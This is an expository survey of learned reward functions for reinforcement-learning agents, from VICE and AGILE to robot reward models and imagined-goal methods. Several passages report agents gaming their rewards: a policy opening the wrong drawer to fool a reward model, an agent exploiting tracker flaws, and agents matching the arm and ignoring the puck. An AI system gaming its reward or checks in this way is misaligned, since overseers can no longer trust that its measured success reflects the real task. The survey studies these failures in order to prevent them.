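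The ANY query removes one of the vacuum cleaner's exploits, which is to dump its dirt and clean it up again. If the room is certainly clean at some step, Q is already log 1 = 0, so the machine gains nothing by repeating the job. But it also loses nothing by dumping the dirt and leaving it there, so ANY is the wrong query for a result that has to last.

The ANY formula also treats success at each step as independent of the other steps. This is reasonable for repeated throws of a ball, but not when a classifier is unsure about an unchanging scene. Suppose a box half hides a cup, and the classifier gives a 0.2 probability that the cup is on the shelf. If the agent waits for 20 steps without moving anything, its ANY probability rises to 0.99.

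Fu and colleagues first tested the queries with hand-written event probabilities. In Lobber, a simulated robot arm throws a block towards a goal, and the event probability falls as the block gets farther from the goal. The block's average distance from the goal was about the same under both queries (0.61 for ANY and 0.59 for ALL), but its closest approach was nearer under ANY (0.25) than under ALL (0.36). This fits the idea that an ANY agent can take some bad steps in exchange for one very good one. They report the same pattern for Half-Cheetah running to a goal position, but the printed figures for ALL are inconsistent, because the minimum distance (2.01) is larger than the average (1.33).

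### Learning the event from success examples

When nobody can write the event probability by hand, a network can learn it from success examples, which are states in which the event happened. The simplest way is to train a classifier once and keep it fixed. The classifier learns to tell the success examples apart from states collected by a policy that acts at random, and its output then serves as the reward. But as the agent learns, it stops acting at random and reaches states unlike any in the training data. If the classifier wrongly gives some of these states a high score, nothing corrects the error.

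VICE keeps training the classifier while the agent learns. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Train the discriminator to tell the success examples from these records.
3. Update the policy under the chosen query.

If the agent starts to exploit a state in which the task isn't done, that state appears among the failures in the next round and its score falls. The discriminator has the form that AIRL uses, with the event probability in place of exp f:

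D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is again the policy's action probability. If p is 0.6 and π is 0.2, then D is 0.75 and the reward, log D − log(1 − D), is 1.10.

The query also determines which states a person should supply. Under ALL, the examples should come from every stage of a successful run. They are then full demonstrations, and the method becomes a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Under AT, the examples should come from the chosen step, and under ANY, from the first step where the event happens. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the practical algorithm only approximates their theory, because the states the agent visits aren't an unbiased sample of failures.

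The researchers tested VICE on three simulated tasks. In Maze, a point had to reach a goal that the agent could see only in a small overhead image, with 1,000 success examples. In Ant, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a spot 3 metres away, with 500 examples. In Pusher, a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a goal, using images and joint readings, with 10,000 examples. For comparison, they trained some agents on a fixed classifier, whose failure examples came from a random policy, and others on a true binary reward, which was 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the mean final distance to the goal over five runs, so lower is better.

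| Task and query | Fixed classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze, ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant, ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant, ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher, ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher, ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The fixed classifier failed on Ant and Pusher. Under the ALL query, the ant started 3 metres from the goal and ended 2.71 metres from it. Under ANY, it ended farther away than it started. VICE learned from the same kind of success examples, so much of its advantage probably came from using more recent failure examples. The choice of query mattered far less, since VICE's distances under ALL and ANY were nearly the same on every task.

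VICE also beat the true reward on Ant and Pusher, but this doesn't mean that it specified those tasks more accurately. The true reward is zero everywhere outside the goal region, so an agent that never enters the region has nothing to learn from. VICE's reward can rise gradually as the agent's states come to resemble the examples, so the agent can learn before it reaches the goal. On Pusher, VICE did about as well as a hand-designed reward based on the distances between the arm, the block and the goal. Computing that reward requires the block's position, which a robot with only a camera usually doesn't have.

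On Maze, agents trained on the true reward finished closer to the goal, at a distance of 0.11, compared with 0.20 and 0.23 for VICE. The maze was small, and the agent could presumably find the goal by wandering, so it needed less guidance and the errors in the learned reward mattered more.

Providing examples for VICE also took a lot of work, even though a person could do it without knowing how to push. A single pushing task used ten thousand images, and a second task would need a new set of images and a new classifier.

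### One reward model for many instructions

AGILE, the system that Bahdanau and colleagues built in 2018, has a discriminator that takes an instruction as well as a state, so a single network can reward an agent for many tasks. For an instruction c and a state s, D(c, s) is the probability that the pair came from the examples. The examples are instructions with images of states that satisfy them. The failures are states the agent has recently visited, each with the instruction it was following at the time. Training minimises the loss

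L = average of −log(1 − D(c, s)) over the agent's pairs + average of −log D(c, g) over the examples,

where g is a goal state from the dataset. If D gives 0.9 to an image of a finished red L with the right instruction, that example's loss is only 0.11. If it gives 0.9 to one of the agent's half-built Ls, the loss for that state is 2.30. A correct L built by the agent would also count as a failure here, so AGILE discards the agent's highest-scoring states before training on the rest.

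The agent's reward is 1 if D(c, s) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A state that scores 0.51 therefore gets the same reward as one that scores 0.99, and the agent gains nothing by making a finished L look more like the typical example. However, a wrong state that scores above 0.5 also gets the full reward. The agent receives the reward at every step where the score is above 0.5, so unlike an agent under the ANY query, it benefits from leaving a finished arrangement alone.

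GAIL, in contrast, learns one task, scores actions as well as states, and gives a graded reward. In an earlier version of their paper, Bahdanau and colleagues argued that the threshold was better than log D, which they took to be GAIL's reward. They later corrected that reward to −log(1 − D) in their notation, which they hadn't tried but expected to work. Their experiments therefore don't show that the threshold improves on GAIL.

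#### Spatial relations

Bahdanau and colleagues first tested AGILE on GridLU-Relations, a task for which they could also program the true reward. Its five-by-five grid contains blocks of three shapes and three colours. The 990 instructions, written in a formal code, describe spatial relations that the agent must create, such as a red circle directly above a blue square or the agent itself next to a triangle.

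AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of episodes and learned faster than an agent that used the same learning algorithm with the true reward. That agent reached 99.9% only when the researchers also trained it to predict when rewards would arrive.

The researchers suspect that AGILE benefited from early mistakes in its reward model. A false positive is a state that the model rewards even though the task isn't done. During the first 20 million steps, the false-positive rate was between 20% and 50%, depending on the settings. Rewards were therefore easy to get at first and became harder as the model improved, which may have led the agent towards the real task in stages. If so, AGILE had the same kind of advantage over a true but sparse reward as VICE had on Ant and Pusher.

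The researchers gave the reward model some help by arranging its network to mirror the grammar of each instruction. A plainer network that read the instruction as a sequence of symbols still reached 97.5%. The researchers also kept 10% of the instructions out of training, and the agent did as well on these as on the others. The language has only 12 words, for colours, shapes, relations and the agent, so the new instructions were almost certainly new combinations of familiar words. The test doesn't show what AGILE would do with an unfamiliar word.

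The number of examples made a large difference. With 8,000 examples, or about eight per instruction, the agent succeeded about 60% of the time. It needed around 130,000, or more than 130 per instruction, to do its best.

#### Shapes without a programmed reward

GridLU-Arrangements has 36 instructions for building Ls, circles and other shapes. Bahdanau and colleagues deliberately didn't program a true reward for it, to reproduce the conditions in which someone might need AGILE. Every episode began with four blocks of one colour, and half of the episodes had four more in a second colour, which the agent had to work around. The researchers trained AGILE with ten random seeds and kept the agent that scored best on its own learned reward, since they had no other automatic measure.

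People then judged the final grid in each of 200 episodes. The agent had made the right shape in 58% of them, including 92% of those with four blocks but only 24% of those with eight. In the failed episodes, it tended to work towards the right shape but got stuck when blocks of the other colour were in the way. This suggests that the policy was weaker than the reward model, but the researchers couldn't measure how often the reward model was right without a true reward.

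Training used 100,000 examples out of about 390 million correct end states. Bahdanau and colleagues describe this as less than 0.3% of the total, and it is actually about 0.026%. But this percentage makes the examples look sparser than they were, because most of the variety comes from where the agent stands and where the irrelevant blocks lie. They count only 434 ways to place and orient the shapes, which with three colours gives 1,302 combinations, so the dataset contained about 77 examples of each on average. AGILE did have to learn to ignore the rest of the grid, but it didn't have to guess what most of the correct shapes looked like.

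#### Changing the rules after training

Separating what to do from how to do it should make a learned reward reusable. To check this, Bahdanau and colleagues trained AGILE on the spatial relations and then made all red square blocks immovable. Almost all the instructions remained possible. For instance, the agent could still put a blue circle above a red square by moving the circle instead of the square.

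The success rate on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%. The researchers then froze the reward model and continued to train the policy on its output, without any new examples, and success rose to 69.3%. The frozen reward had kept some of the meaning of the instructions, since the policy could use it to learn moves it had not needed before. But the policy regained only 17 of the 46 percentage points it had lost, and the success rates don't show whether the remaining gap came from errors in the reward or from the difficulty of unlearning old behavior.

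### General reward models for robots

AGILE could handle new combinations of words, but only in the grid world where it had trained. Later researchers turned to foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of text, images or video, which others can adapt. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 methods that use such networks to judge robots. It describes rewards learned from success examples as part of an earlier approach, in which each task or domain had its own reward. The newer models typically take a video of the robot and an instruction in ordinary language, so one model can score tasks for which nobody has supplied examples.

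A policy often trains against a frozen copy of such a model, as it once did against a fixed classifier. The agent's latest failures are then no longer used to correct the reward. Large collections of robot recordings can't easily supply failures instead because they consist mostly of successes, so researchers have created failure examples from the successful recordings.

#### Rewinding a success

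*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict progress on a scale from 0 to 1, using the fraction of a successful video that has passed as the target. It turns a successful video into a failure by stopping at a random frame and adding some of the preceding frames in reverse order, so a robot that had just grasped a cup appears to drop it. If a 100-frame video stops at frame 60 and rewinds by 20 frames, the target rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. The model also learns to predict zero progress for a video that doesn't match its instruction.

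The training data included about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's surroundings, and about 356,000 recordings from a public collection of robot data. Agents using the resulting reward had a success rate of 79% on eight new simulated tasks, about twice that of the best competing reward model. On a pair of real robot arms, an hour of practice raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%. Three of these tasks involved something new, such as a cluttered table or an unfamiliar way of naming an object.

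The artificial failures were important. Zhang and colleagues had the model score failed, nearly successful and successful attempts, and compared its ranking with the correct one. The correlation was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it.

They also found that a model can learn to count frames instead of using what the video shows. When they gave the network the position of every frame, the correlation between its scores and progress through successful videos rose from 0.79 to 0.85, but its ranking of failed and successful attempts worsened from 0.82 to 0.71. This shows that a reward model can look better on successful demonstrations while becoming less useful for training. They therefore marked only the first frame.

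ReWiND's learned reward guides the robot towards the goal, but a person still has to reset the scene during practice and signal when the robot has succeeded. This signal earns the robot a bonus and ends the attempt. Zhang and colleagues considered detecting success with a threshold on the progress score, much as AGILE does with D, but the range of scores varied too much between new tasks.

#### Changing the instruction

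In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make that final judgement. Given a recording of a whole attempt, it grades the outcome from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The team chose grades over a yes-or-no reward after a test in simulation. Policies trained on a learned progress score did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, while those trained on a learned yes-or-no reward did much worse.

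Changing the instruction paired with a successful video produced examples of failure. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became an example of failing to clean the pot. Cutting successful videos short while keeping the original instruction produced examples of partial progress. Automatic checks removed generated examples that made no sense, and people verified every example in the test set.

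For the smaller of their two models, these artificial failures reduced the average error on the test set from 1.450 grades to 0.845. The larger model had an error of 0.665, the lowest of the 22 models they tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a general model from August 2025, was close behind at 0.691. Lee and colleagues then used the larger model to train a real robot arm on two tasks that its training data had not included. The figures are success rates over 20 trials:

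| Reward used in training | Move a toy monkey on to a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person's judgement | 75% | 90% |

The specialised model was far more useful than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained for robotics. It came close to the human judge on the drawer task, with a difference of two trials out of 20, but not on the toy task. For each task, a person supplied only the instruction, with no demonstrations or success examples, although the starting policy had learned from demonstrations of other tasks.

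#### What the general models miss

Later in 2026, Liang and colleagues compared 27 evaluators, including specialised and general models, on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best were good at comparing finished attempts. When GPT-6.1 Sol scored several attempts at the same task, it gave the most complete one the highest score at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would have picked that one less than half the time.

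They were much worse at detecting when a robot lost progress. GPT-6.1 Sol, when given the frames in order, had the best overall balance between catching these losses and avoiding false alarms, but it caught only 24% of the losses. In one video, a robot putting books away knocked over the shelf. Liang and colleagues plotted nine evaluators' scores for this video, and only five of the evaluators lowered their scores when the shelf fell.

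Wrong placements were especially hard to detect. A dropped object is visible in the robot's movement, but placing an object in the wrong bowl looks just like placing it in the right one, so the evaluator has to compare the destination with the instruction. Specialised evaluators were better at this than general ones, but none detected more than half of the resulting losses of progress. None of the evaluators could report that the camera view was insufficient. When the view showed nothing relevant to the task, most evaluators that compared pairs of frames still reported progress.

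Such errors can be harmless when a person uses the scores to choose among recorded attempts, but a policy in training can learn to trigger them. *CriticHack* (2026) reports an experiment where a simulated robot had to open a particular drawer and received its reward from Robometer, another general reward model. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own signal of task completion raised only the success rate.

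RoboReward 8B produced the same effect as Robometer, even though it was trained on successful videos with changed instructions, which should teach a model to reject the wrong object. The effect also appeared on a physical robot. *CriticHack* traces it to the policy's other failures. Most of them made little progress and scored low, so opening even the wrong drawer improved the score, though opening the right one scored higher still. A designer who checked only that the reward model preferred successes and that the success rate was rising would have missed the problem.

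This explanation lets one predict the exploit before training, using only the starting policy's attempts. In a stacking task, the researchers predicted which of three object arrangements would lead the policy to exploit Robometer. In that arrangement, training raised the share of stacks made with the wrong object from 20% to 69%, and there was no such rise in the other two.

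## Having an agent practise goals it imagines

The methods described so far need somebody to choose the tasks before training. The owner of a household robot might want a cup moved one day and a drawer closed the next, and few owners would collect demonstrations or thousands of success examples for each request. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) proposed training the robot first and choosing the task later. During training, their agent generates goals, tries to reach them and scores itself. Afterwards, a person gives it a photograph of the desired result, and the agent tries to make the scene match.

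To score itself, the agent needs a measure of how close the scene is to a goal. Comparing the current image with the goal image pixel by pixel works badly. If a small puck is on a plain table, the number of differing pixels is the same whether the puck is 5 cm or 30 cm from its target, as long as the two positions don't overlap. The agent would get no credit for pushing the puck most of the way.

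### Compressing images with a variational autoencoder

Nair and colleagues measure closeness in the latent space of a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, giving a mean and a standard deviation for each. Training draws a random value for each number from the corresponding normal distribution, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from these values. Both networks learn by minimising

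reconstruction error + β · KL.

The first term is large when the rebuilt pixels differ from the original ones. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distributions are from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For one latent number with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

If the encoder gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image, this penalty is zero, but the decoder receives no information about the image. If the encoder represents a puck's position with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the KL divergence is 2.31. Nair and colleagues set β to 5, which makes the penalty about 11.5, so encoding the position this precisely lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than that.

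The penalty pulls the latent vectors of all images towards the same region, so the agent can get new goals by drawing random vectors from that region, which usually decode to plausible images. The random noise forces neighbouring vectors to decode to similar images, which makes distances between vectors more meaningful. An ordinary autoencoder has neither the noise nor the penalty, and Nair and colleagues found that distances in its latent space often didn't lead to meaningful behaviour.

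### The practice loop

Their method, reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG), works as follows:

1. Run a random policy and save the camera images.
2. Train the VAE on these images and fit a normal distribution to their latent vectors.
3. Draw a latent goal z_g from this distribution.
4. Run the policy, which chooses actions from the current latent vector and z_g, and record each step.
5. Replace the goals of some recorded steps, compute the rewards and update the policy.
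6. Repeat from step 3, occasionally retraining the VAE on newer images.

The retraining in the last step matters because a better policy reaches situations that the random policy never produced. The reward for a step is the negative distance to the goal,

r = −‖z′ − z_g‖,

where z′ is the latent vector of the image after the step. Although this reward is never positive, the agent can't avoid the penalty by finishing early, because each episode has a fixed length.

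To update the policy, RIG learns a function Q(z, a, z_g), which estimates the return from taking action a at latent point z and then continuing towards z_g. Training moves this estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(z′, a′, z_g),

the reward for the step plus the discounted estimate for the best next action a′. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher estimates. This calculation needs a step, a goal and a reward, but the goal needn't be the one the agent was pursuing when it took the step.

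### Using one step for many goals

Suppose an agent pursuing the goal (3, 0) takes a step that ends at the latent point (1, 0). That point is 2 units from the goal, so the reward is −2. If the program relabels the step with the goal (1, 1), the reward becomes −1. The action and its effect on the scene are the same, so both versions are valid training data. A robot that records 10,000 steps can therefore learn from far more than 10,000 combinations of step and goal.

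An earlier method, hindsight experience replay (Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017), takes the new goals from states the agent reached later in the same episode. If the agent aims for (3, 0) but ends at (1, 2), the episode becomes a successful example of reaching (1, 2). The method is especially helpful when the agent gets a reward only at the goal, but it can only use goals on the path the agent took.

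RIG takes half of its training goals from later states in the episode and half from the VAE's distribution. On a simulated pushing task, either source alone did much better than no relabelling, and the even mix did best by a large margin. On the other simulated tasks in this comparison, the mix matched or beat the alternatives. Nair and colleagues also tried the mix on robot tasks where the agent received true positions instead of images. With distance-based rewards, hindsight replay alone often failed on these tasks, while the mix performed reasonably well.

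They also compared ways of computing the reward. One alternative divides each latent difference by the encoder's standard deviation, which has a neater probabilistic interpretation. It did much worse than plain distance, perhaps because very small standard deviations produce enormous penalties. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference of 1 counts as 10. Pixel differences also worked less well, and the agent learned more slowly from them.

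### Tests in simulation and on a robot

In simulation, a robot arm had to reach positions, push one or two pucks, open a door, and pick up a ball and place it elsewhere. RIG ended closer to the goals than three earlier methods, even though they practised on real goal images from the same distribution as the test goals. On the hardest tasks, the only other agent that found a workable solution was given the true positions of the arm and objects. RIG came close to that agent overall and beat it at pushing two pucks, probably because an agent rewarded based on true positions could get stuck where every small movement lowered its reward.

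However, the earlier methods were not designed for this setting. Hindsight replay, for instance, had to work directly on pixels with a pixel-based reward. The comparison therefore shows that the latent space helped, but it is weaker evidence of how RIG would compare with a method designed for goal images.

On a real robot arm, RIG learned to reach positions from about 10,000 samples, or an hour of practice, and nearly matched an agent with access to the true state. Pushing a puck took about 25,000 samples. The researchers could not locate the puck automatically, so the learning curve for pushing shows only the agent's own latent reward. That reward rose steadily, but it can rise without the agent getting better at the task, so they measured the puck's final position by hand in 15 trials. The puck ended an average of 4.5 cm from the target with RIG and 14.9 cm with hindsight replay on pixels.

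### What a goal image specifies

After this practice, a person still has to specify the task with a goal image. Providing one takes much less work than collecting the 10,000 success examples that VICE used for pushing, but a single image also specifies details that don't matter. A photograph of a finished L fixes its position and orientation, and even the positions of the irrelevant blue blocks, so an agent that built a perfect L elsewhere on the table would get a low reward, which is a false negative. A set of examples with Ls in different places can show that position is irrelevant.

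The encoder determines how much each of these details counts. It is trained to reconstruct pixels accurately, with no information about the task. A robot arm covers many pixels, so leaving out its position makes the reconstruction much worse. A small puck covers few, so encoding its position may add more to the training loss than the better reconstruction removes. If the latent vector leaves out the puck, the agent can get the full reward with the puck in the wrong place, which is a false positive.

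The person who takes the photograph sees none of this. Giving the same goal image to two robots with different encoders could, in effect, set them different tasks.

### Goals that the scene doesn't allow

RIG assumes that the agent can reach any state in its training images from wherever it starts. If the robot sees a red puck in one episode and a blue puck in the next, the VAE may generate a goal with a red puck when only the blue one is on the table, and the agent then gets a reward for trying to reach an impossible goal.

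To prevent this, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2019), in *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*, gave the VAE the first image of each episode as context. The decoder rebuilds a later image from two latent vectors, one for the context and one for the current state. The KL penalty applies only to the state vector, so training tends to put whatever stays the same during the episode, such as the puck's colour and the lighting, in the context vector. The state vector then mostly encodes what changes, such as the puck's position.

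To imagine a goal, the agent draws a new state vector and keeps the context. The result shows the puck that is actually on the table, but in a different place. The context drops out of the reward because it is the same for the current state and the goal.

In a simulated pushing task where the puck had a random colour in each episode, RIG never improved on its initial random policy. The contextual version, CC-RIG, approached the performance of an agent that knew the true positions. The researchers then trained a real arm to push 20 different objects, starting from about three hours of random interaction. The table gives the object's average final distance from its desired position in the camera image, over 40 attempts, and the median physical distance, over 10 attempts.

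| Method and objects | Distance in the image (pixels) | Physical distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| RIG, training objects | 93.9 | 17.1 |
| CC-RIG, training objects | 56.8 | 14.0 |
| CC-RIG, new objects | 53.1 | 11.5 |

The image distances are stronger evidence than the physical distances. With only 10 attempts and a standard deviation of about 7 to 8 cm on the training objects, the physical difference of 3 cm could easily be due to chance. The new objects may also have been easier to push. Even in the best result, the object ended up more than 10 cm from its target.

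Nair and colleagues also inspected the decoder's images. If the object is missing from a reconstruction, the latent vector probably doesn't contain enough information to reward moving it. This check is useful and doesn't require the object's true position, but a good reconstruction doesn't show how much the object affects the distance between latent vectors.

A new scene may also allow actions the robot has never tried there, such as opening an unfamiliar drawer. In *What Can I Do Here?*, Khazatsky, Nair and colleagues (2021) trained a model on recordings from many scenes to predict possible outcomes from a single image. In a new scene, the robot draws goals from this model and practises them. They report that the robot learned to open drawers and to grasp and place objects with only five minutes of practice there. However, the method assumes that the earlier recordings end in successful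 outcomes of the kind people will later request. The imagined goals therefore reflect some human choice about what is worth doing, unlike RIG's random images.

### Practice that stays close to the start

A second problem is that RIG's imagined goals resemble the states it has already visited. A robot that moves at random in front of a door rarely opens it, so nearly all its images show the door closed. The VAE then generates mostly closed doors as goals, and practising them produces more images of closed doors.

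Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, break this cycle by giving rare states more weight when they train the model that proposes goals. If q(s) is the model's estimate of how common state s is, the weight is

w(s) = q(s)^α,

with α between −1 and 0. Suppose 90% of the images show a closed door and 10% an open one. With α at 0, the proportions stay the same. At −0.5, open doors make up 25% of the weighted data, and at −1 they make up half. The agent then practises opening the door more often, which produces new images, including some with the door open at new angles.

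The aim is to maximise the mutual information between the goal G and the state S that the agent reaches,

I(S; G) = H(G) − H(G | S).

H(G) measures how varied the goals are, and H(G | S) measures how uncertain the goal is once the final state is known. With four equally likely goals, H(G) is 2 bits. An agent that always reaches its goal leaves no uncertainty and scores 2 bits. One that ignores its goals scores zero, because the final state gives no information about the goal. An agent that has only one goal and always reaches it also scores zero. The objective therefore discourages both setting varied goals without pursuing them and mastering a single easy goal.

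Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the goals become evenly spread over all the states that can occur, even if those states aren't known in advance. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a maze, and Skew-Fit was the only method that made significant progress. The other methods mostly set goals near the start, except for one that gave a bonus for new states, which led the robot to neglect its goals.

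The researchers also trained a real robot arm to open a door, using only images. With ordinary RIG, the arm began to open the door after about five hours. With Skew-Fit, it opened the door occasionally after three hours and succeeded about 95% of the time after five and a half. They judged each attempt by whether the final door angle matched the goal image.

Covering all states evenly suits an agent that might be given any of them as a goal, but people ask for some states much more often than others. The method treats an open door and a broken one alike if they are equally rare. The agent will also practise states that are rare for trivial reasons, such as an unusual arm position.

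### Rewarding the object and ignoring the arm

More practice doesn't help if the reward measures the wrong thing. Suppose the first latent number describes the arm's position and the second the puck's, and an agent at (0, 0) has to reach (3, 1). If it only moves the arm into place, it ends at (3, 0) with a reward of −1. If it pushes the puck into place but leaves the arm elsewhere, it ends at (0, 1) with a reward of −3. An agent that can't easily do both therefore gets more reward by ignoring the puck.

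*ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) reports this behaviour in agents trained with Skew-Fit. In two pushing tasks with obstacles on the table, the agents received goal images with the arm and the puck in different places, and they consistently matched the arm's position instead of the puck's.

ROLL removes everything except the objects from the image before it computes the reward. It first learns what the background and the robot look like from recordings of the robot moving in an empty scene. When someone later adds an object, ROLL subtracts the background and the robot, and the remaining pixels should belong to the object. One VAE encodes the full image so that the policy's input includes the arm, while a second encodes only the object and supplies the goals and rewards.

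The arm sometimes hides the puck, which leaves this second image empty. ROLL therefore adds a network with memory that infers the object's position from earlier frames, and trains it to give the same encoding when part of the object is artificially hidden. In a test that hid 85% of the puck's pixels, the estimated position was off by about 1 cm on average, compared with 3.1 cm without the memory network.

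ROLL learned faster than Skew-Fit and finished with the object closer to its target on four of five simulated tasks. On the fifth, opening a door, final performance was similar. Latent distance also tracked the object's true distance from the target much better when it was computed from the object alone than from the whole scene. In the obstacle task where the arm often hid the puck, replacing the object encoder with a whole-scene encoder prevented the agent from learning. These results show that an arm can badly distort the reward, though the experiments didn't test separately whether smaller objects are more likely to be ignored.

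The comparison also depends on Wang and colleagues' choice to measure only the object's final position, whereas the original RIG tests also counted the arm's. An agent that matches only the arm's position has met part of the goal in those earlier tests but none of it in ROLL's. By removing the arm from the reward, the designers specified that its position doesn't matter. This is reasonable for pushing a puck but wrong if the user wants the arm to move out of the way afterwards. ROLL also requires a static background, so on a moving robot it would need a different way to find objects.

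When a scene has several objects, a single distance for the whole scene rewards the agent only for getting all of them into place at once. *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) uses a model that gives each object one vector for its appearance and another for its position. In the paper's method, SMORL, the agent imagines a new position for one object at a time. At test time, it extracts the objects from the goal image and works through them in turn, assuming that moving one doesn't disturb the others.

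The researchers identify the object in each frame by its appearance and give a fixed penalty when no close match is visible. They first considered following each object with the model's built-in tracker, but as the agent learned, it engaged in reward hacking by finding flaws in the tracking that gave it the maximum reward without any corresponding change in the scene.

SMORL did about as well as the best earlier method at pushing objects from fixed starting positions, and significantly better than RIG and Skew-Fit when the starting positions were random. It did much worse than an agent given the objects' true positions. Zadaianchuk and colleagues suspect that hidden objects and detection errors explain part of this gap.

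### Measuring closeness by what happens next

All these methods measure closeness by comparing encodings of images, but states that look alike can be hard to move between. A puck just behind a wall looks close to one just in front of it, although the robot may need many steps to move it from one side to the other. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaced visual similarity with the probability that an action will lead to the goal.

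Their method trains a classifier on the agent's own recordings. Each input consists of a state, an action and a possible future state g. In the positive examples, g really did follow later in the same episode, with nearer states more likely to be chosen. In the negative examples, g comes from a randomly chosen part of the recordings. One network encodes the state and action, another encodes g, and the classifier's score f is the inner product of the two encodings. At its best, the score is

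f(s, a, g) = log( p(g | s, a) / p(g) ).

Here p(g | s, a) is the discounted probability of reaching g after taking action a in state s, and p(g) is how common g is in the recordings overall. Suppose p(g) is 0.02. If moving left leads to g with probability 0.06, the score is log 3, or 1.10. If moving right leads there with probability 0.01, the score is −0.69, so a policy trained to maximise the score moves left. p(g) is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice.

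The score replaces the Q-function that RIG learns from its distances, so no separate reward is needed. The encoders need to keep only what helps predict which states will follow, and don't have to reconstruct pixels. Later states serve here as positive examples for the main learning algorithm, whereas hindsight replay uses them to relabel data for another algorithm.

The method succeeded less than half the time on two difficult simulated tasks with camera images, pushing an object and moving one between bins, but none of the competing methods made any progress. Eysenbach and colleagues also trained agents to steer a simulated ant through mazes using only existing recordings. For this test they added a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. The table compares this version with behavioural cloning on relabelled goals and with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns a Q-function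 without relabelling. Higher scores are better.

| Maze | Goal-based cloning | IQL | Contrastive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 65.4 | 87.5 | 79.8 |
| Small, varied goals | 60.9 | 62.2 | 77.6 |
| Medium | 58.1 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| Medium, varied goals | 67.3 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| Large | 32.4 | 39.6 | 48.6 |
| Large, varied goals | 36.9 | 47.5 | 54.1 |

The contrastive method beat IQL in five of the six tests, by about 15 points in the small maze with varied goals, 7 to 9 points in the large mazes and less than 2 points in the medium ones. Some of this advantage may come from relabelling, which IQL didn't use. The method's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover these agents. The proof requires discarding recordings in which the agent would have acted very differently if it had been pursuing the state it actually reached. Eysenbach and colleagues skipped this step because it could reduce performance.

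A better measure of closeness still doesn't identify which parts of the goal matter. If the goal is a complete image, the agent has to reproduce the arm's position as well as the puck's. In one maze experiment where the ant could practise, the researchers avoided a similar problem by using only the ant's horizontal position as the goal, so its legs could be arranged in any way. This is easy when the state is a list of coordinates, but harder with a photograph, which has no separate entry for the puck.

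## Imagining goals with language and pretrained models

Unlike a photograph, a sentence can name the puck and leave out the arm. Language can also describe outcomes the agent has never seen, whereas RIG and Skew-Fit draw image goals from a model of what it has already seen. An agent that knows the phrases "grasp the lion", "grow the lion" and "grasp the tree" can combine their words into "grow the tree", even if it has never seen a tree grow. But it has no example of success at the new task, so it has to infer from the other phrases what success would be.

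### Recombining known sentences

In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) tested this idea with an agent they named IMAGINE. It acts in Playground, a simulated two-dimensional world where each scene contains three objects. These can be animals, plants, furniture or supplies, in red, blue or green. The agent can move around and grasp objects. Animals grow if it brings them food or water, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows. The agent receives each object's type, colour, size and position as numbers, so it doesn't have to recognise objects in images.

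A program simulates a parent who never gives instructions or rewards. When the agent chooses a goal, the program puts the necessary objects in the scene, along with some irrelevant ones. At the end of the episode, it describes what the agent achieved, in sentences such as "you grasp red door". The agent removes the word "you" and adds the rest to its list of goals.

The descriptions also supply the training data for a reward function. Each final state becomes a success example for the sentences the partner used and a failure example for every other goal on the list. A classifier learns from these pairs to predict whether a state satisfies a sentence. It scores each object separately and gives a reward of 1 if any object scores above 0.5. AGILE's discriminator also classifies pairs of sentences and states, but it needs a prepared set of success examples, while IMAGINE collects its own during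 training.

The agent imagines new goals by finding two known sentences that differ in exactly one word and treating the differing words as interchangeable. From "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it infers that "grasp" and "grow" can replace each other. It can then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", which is a sensible goal. The same swap also turns "grasp red lamp" into "grow red lamp", which no agent can achieve.

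The partner never described a growing plant, so the agent had no success example for the tree. Before it started imagining goals, the agent treated plants like animals and brought them food or water equally often. But from examples with animals, the reward function had learned to detect a change in size when a sentence contains "grow", and a tree changes size only if it gets water. When the agent practised the imagined goal, it was therefore rewarded for bringing water but not food, and it gradually brought more water. The partner made this easier by placing water in the scene whenever the agent chose to grow a plant.

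#### Generalisation and exploration

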